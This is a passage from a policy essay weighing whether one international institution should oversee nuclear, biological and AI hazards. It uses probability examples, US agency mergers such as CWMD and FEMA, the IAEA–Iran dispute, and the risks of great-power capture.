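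Russia and China would be unlikely to trust a laboratory run only by the European Commission or the United States. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by sending samples to a network of 26 laboratories, including laboratories in China, Russia and the United States, and regularly comparing their results. Governments could build an AI network on the same principle. Two laboratories in rival countries would run their own AI tools on the same material, and inspectors would check any findings that differed.

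## The dangers of putting all oversight in one body

Two laboratories in rival countries can catch each other's mistakes because neither depends on the other. An all-hazards institution would give up some of that independence. Its oversight of several hazards could fail at once, and its managers might neglect work that is hard to measure. A dispute over one hazard could disrupt work on the others. A great power could capture or block the whole institution, and the institution might also become too powerful.

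### Failing together

Suppose that three separate bodies oversee nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. A body fails if it closes or if deadlock among its members stops it from providing useful oversight. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If a single institution oversees all three hazards and has the same 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three lose useful oversight is one in 10.

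| Hazards left unguarded | Three bodies | One body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected number | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If every body has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a single body overseeing three hazards leaves the same expected number unguarded as three separate bodies. The choice therefore depends on how much worse it is for oversight to fail everywhere at once. Suppose one unguarded hazard does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and three do 9. The expected harm is then 0.36 units with separate bodies that fail independently and 0.9 with a single body. A merger would have to cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 4 per cent to match the expected harm under separate bodies.

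But joint failure may not be so much worse. If a single unguarded hazard were enough to ruin civilization, leaving others unguarded would add no further harm, and the single institution would be safer, because separate bodies leave at least one hazard unguarded 27 per cent of the time. More realistically, each unguarded hazard might have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be almost the same, at about 1.5 per cent with separate bodies and 1.4 per cent with one.

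Separate bodies are much safer where one provides a backup for another. Someone who uses AI to make a virus may have to get past the safeguards on the model and then past DNA screening. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of any other, the chance that oversight of both barriers fails is 1 per cent with separate bodies and 10 per cent with a single body. The close connection between AI and biology is therefore the best reason for the two fields to share information, but also a good reason to manage them separately.

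Real bodies depend on the same governments for money, so they are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a funding crisis disables all three, and each body's total chance of failing is still 10 per cent. The chance that all three fail is then about 5 per cent, which is half the figure for a single institution but 50 times the figure for three fully independent bodies.

A merger might also change the failure rate. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Wars and other outside shocks were a leading cause, and new organizations and those with few members were more likely to dissolve. An all-hazards institution would probably have many members, but it would also be new, whereas the IAEA has lasted 69 years.

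A single institution seems more likely to become paralysed than to close. Julia Gray, another political scientist, classified about half of a group of international economic organizations as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which keep operating but make little progress towards their goals. The healthier ones tended to have good staff and some freedom to act. A merger could therefore help biological oversight, since the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny support unit has very little freedom, but it would put much more at risk in nuclear inspections.

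### Work that is hard to measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Because the employee's time is limited, a large reward for the measurable work leads the employee to spend less time on everything else. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend more time on the test and less on encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better with a fixed salary, even though it gives the employee less reason to work hard. The employer can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong reward for the first cannot draw effort away from the second.

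Nuclear accounting is fairly easy to measure. The IAEA can tell its board how many seals it checked and whether it met its goals for detecting missing plutonium. AI evaluators might report that they tested 12 models and found nothing alarming, but that could mean the models were safe or the tests were poor. If the director of a combined body moved ten posts from AI evaluation to nuclear accounting, the number of inspections would visibly rise, and nobody could show what the evaluators would have found.

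Even a body that oversees a single hazard can favor work that is easy to measure over work that matters more. In the 1980s the IAEA set its inspection targets largely by how much nuclear material a country had declared. It therefore spent over half its inspection effort in Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries, while Iraq was working on a bomb. Looking for undeclared plants was more important, but that work was much harder to measure.

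The institution could also neglect other hazards in favor of AI. Ministers excited or frightened by AI might push it to hire AI evaluators, while letting routine uranium accounting decline until some uranium went missing.

International civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries, which weakens the effect, but they still compete for promotions and budgets. An all-hazards institution could protect its less measurable work by giving each hazard its own budget and career path and having outside experts judge the quality of AI evaluations. These measures would probably work but would make the institution more like three separate bodies.

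### Two American mergers

In December 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security formed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) by merging its nuclear detection office with most of its health office, which dealt with biological and chemical threats. CWMD had at most about 250 staff, about as many as the IAEA's core group of inspectors.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had reviewed the plan in 2016. Defense Daily quotes its finding that the department had not fully assessed the potential problems or compared the benefits with the costs. The department later took some of GAO's advice, such as asking employees for feedback, but GAO (2021) still found low morale and doubts about whether the programmes worked.

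GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that the merged office came last in a 2019 ranking of all comparable federal offices. It scored 37.6 on an index of employee engagement, while the next-lowest part of Homeland Security scored 57.1. One cause was a clash of cultures between the nuclear staff, who had worked mainly with physicists and police to prevent attacks, and the health staff, who had worked mainly with public health officials to respond to them. The nuclear office had requested about three times as much money as the health office in their last year apart, and former health employees told GAO that they felt largely subsumed under the nuclear office's leaders. The Biological Weapons Convention's four staff could be subsumed in a similar way inside the IAEA.

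Some useful work also stopped. The nuclear office had regularly analysed gaps in the country's ability to detect nuclear material, and officials elsewhere in government said that no other agency did this. CWMD's leaders stopped the analyses because they thought the existing ones were good enough. Officials from cities in an earlier pilot project on chemical attacks told GAO that they had not heard from CWMD since 2018. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this kind of neglect, since few people notice when an agency stops looking for its own weaknesses, but ordinary bad management could also explain it.

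The merger did have some successes. Between 2019 and 2020 the share of employees who knew how their work related to the agency's goals rose from 45 to 75 per cent. A programme to help cities detect nuclear material expanded from five to 13 areas, and local officials were mostly satisfied with the equipment and training they received. Some of the office's worst problems, including those with its system for detecting airborne pathogens, began before the merger.

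Congress let CWMD's legal authorization expire in December 2023, and that one lapse unsettled the office's nuclear, biological and chemical work together. The office lost 24 employees, about a tenth of its staff, between October 2023 and February 2024, according to Federal News Network. Congress dismantled it in the 2026 budget, but the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows that most of the work survived at other agencies. Customs officers got the large radiation detectors, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) got the main biological programme.

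Breaking up a merged body has costs too. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects the office's work to have much less influence now that an assistant secretary no longer leads it, although some of the transfers made sense.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a serious failure after a merger. It was independent until 2003, when it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The department took over much of FEMA's work on preparing for disasters, and in 2005 it put almost three-quarters of its grants for local emergency services into programmes aimed at terrorism. In 2004 officials rehearsed the response to a hurricane striking New Orleans, but they postponed a follow-up workshop for lack of travel money. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people across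 the region, and federal help was late and disorganised.

FEMA's merger into the Department of Homeland Security probably worsened its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but state and city officials also made serious mistakes, and FEMA's director had little experience of disasters. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still an independent agency. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA inside the department but returned its preparedness work, restricted the department's power to take away its functions, and required future directors to have relevant experience. FEMA did much better when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. Legal protection for a smaller unit inside a larger institution can therefore help a good deal.

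### Agencies with several missions

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), by Christopher Carrigan of George Washington University, finds that across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes perform worse. The main reason seems to be that they more often have conflicting roles towards the people they deal with, such as helping an industry grow while also policing it.

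A shared inspectorate can be strict with both uranium plants and AI companies, because they are different targets. The conflict of interest would be greater if the same institution inspected AI companies, bought their models and promised poorer countries access to their products. The IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear power, and has managed this conflict tolerably well.

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, argues that combining a regulator's work with other missions can sometimes be better than separating them. According to a Cato Institute review, the book also warns that a poorly performing agency may not improve when politicians break it up. Agencies with several missions may perform worse because Congress gives those missions to agencies that already have difficult jobs, rather than because of the number of missions.

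All of these cases are American. The president and Congress can replace an American agency's leaders or dissolve it, and CWMD lasted only about eight years. Undoing an international merger could require nearly 200 governments to agree. International staff also come from countries that distrust one another, which should make a clash of cultures harder to settle. On the other hand, Congress combined 22 agencies into Homeland Security in a hurry, and diplomats would have more time to plan. The American evidence is a good guide to the problems inside a merged institution, but it probably understates how hard a bad merger would be to correct.

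### Iran and the spread of disputes

The IAEA's conflict with Iran illustrates how a dispute might spread inside an all-hazards institution. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

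In June 2026 the IAEA board demanded access to Iran's nuclear sites and an account of its uranium, but did not refer the case to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). It made the referral on 9 September. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) records the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia, China and Iran said the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Since Russia and China have vetoes, the Council is unlikely to act.

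Iran says it cannot offer safe access to sites that other countries have bombed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption to inspections would blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. This is a fair point about the damaged buildings, but it does not explain why Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material. Iran's president has said the country will accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, so inspections have become something to bargain with.

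Iran also accuses the agency of bias, and its head, Rafael Grossi, has made that accusation easier by running to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general. To win, he needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who complained of the agency's "one-sided and biased reporting". It also cites a newspaper report that China had ruled Grossi out as too close to Washington. This doesn't prove that the agency's findings are wrong, but the head of an inspectorate should not need the support of governments whose disputes it judges.

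If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspected AI companies, China's attitude would matter much more than Iran's refusal to cooperate, because Iran has no frontier developer. China would have to show inspectors some of its companies' most valuable secrets while believing that the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, favoured the United States. It might refuse, or offer access only in return for concessions on Iran. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites would also worry governments with large data centres, since an inspectorate's register of chips could be used as a list of targets.

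To get a rough idea of the size of this danger, suppose that nuclear, biological and AI oversight each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious dispute in a given year, and that in a merged body half of the nuclear and biological disputes would spread to AI inspections. The chance that AI inspections are interrupted that year would rise from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent.

Such disputes have disrupted unrelated work before. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, the IAEA's general conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months, including in work that had nothing to do with Israel.

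But governments can also cooperate on one issue while they disagree on another. While Russia was opposing the IAEA's board over Iran, the agency worked with Russia and Ukraine to arrange a seventh local truce around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so that engineers could repair its power supply. Global Issues reports that Grossi cited progress in verifying Syria's compliance as well. Russia had an obvious interest in preventing an accident at a plant it occupies. China and the United States might similarly keep admitting AI inspectors despite other disputes if each badly wanted to know what the other was building.

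### Capture and vetoes

Great powers already influence inspectorates. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The American government accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani said he was dismissed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which might have weakened the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

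The damage was mostly limited to the OPCW. The IAEA and UNMOVIC kept their own leaders, and their findings in Iraq that winter still did not support American claims. If a single institution had run all these inspections, the United States could have changed the leadership of every team with one vote.

However, a merger would not always help powerful interests. Cihon and colleagues point out that a single institution gives lobbyists one target, but that separate forums can favor powerful countries, which are better able to send people to many of them.

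A great power can also threaten to leave. The United States withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, after criticizing its handling of Covid-19. If the WHO had been part of an all-hazards institution, the United States might have stayed to keep its influence over nuclear inspections. But it might have left anyway, taking a large share of the nuclear inspectors' budget with it. Combining the institutions therefore makes withdrawal less likely but more harmful. This leaves the nuclear regime worse off, since the United States has shown no sign of wanting to leave the IAEA.

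The founders could reduce these dangers by giving the director a single term, so that the director never needs support for re-election, and by barring former directors from other UN posts for a few years. They could also cap each country's share of the budget and give no country a veto. The United States and China would probably resist these rules, and would resist them more if the institution had wider powers. A great power might accept an independent director for a chemical inspectorate but would be much more wary of one who oversaw its AI companies and its nuclear plants.

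### Concentration of power

Some people worry that the institution would have too much power. If it could enter laboratories, license frontier models and restrict DNA sales, whoever controlled it would have a great deal of leverage over governments and companies. Secrecy compartments would limit what most employees knew, but a few people at the top would still see most of the secret information. A joint assessment office would have little of this power.

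In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the international authority's nuclear plants among different countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs. AI models would be harder to protect this way, because someone who seized one data centre could copy the model weights and use them elsewhere. The danger would be greatest if the institution built or stored frontier models instead of only inspecting them.

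No international body has held such power over several hazards, so the evidence is indirect. In 2001, for example, the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Governments had to freeze his assets, although he could not see the evidence or appeal to a court at the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European measures against him violated basic rights. The UN created an independent ombudsperson the next year to review requests for removal from the list, and removed Kadi in 2012. An institution that could shut down an AI company on the basis of secret evidence would invite similar abuses.

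An all-hazards institution would therefore need a court or tribunal that could overturn its decisions, with judges its director did not choose. It should also separate the people who investigate a company from those who decide on its licence. It would also help if the institution's powers over AI expired unless renewed, as long as the rules on nuclear inspection stayed permanent.

Supporters can reply that a weak institution would leave much power with AI companies and their host governments, which are not accountable to most of the world either. This is a good argument for effective oversight of AI, but separate bodies could provide that oversight without giving the same officials authority over uranium and pathogens.
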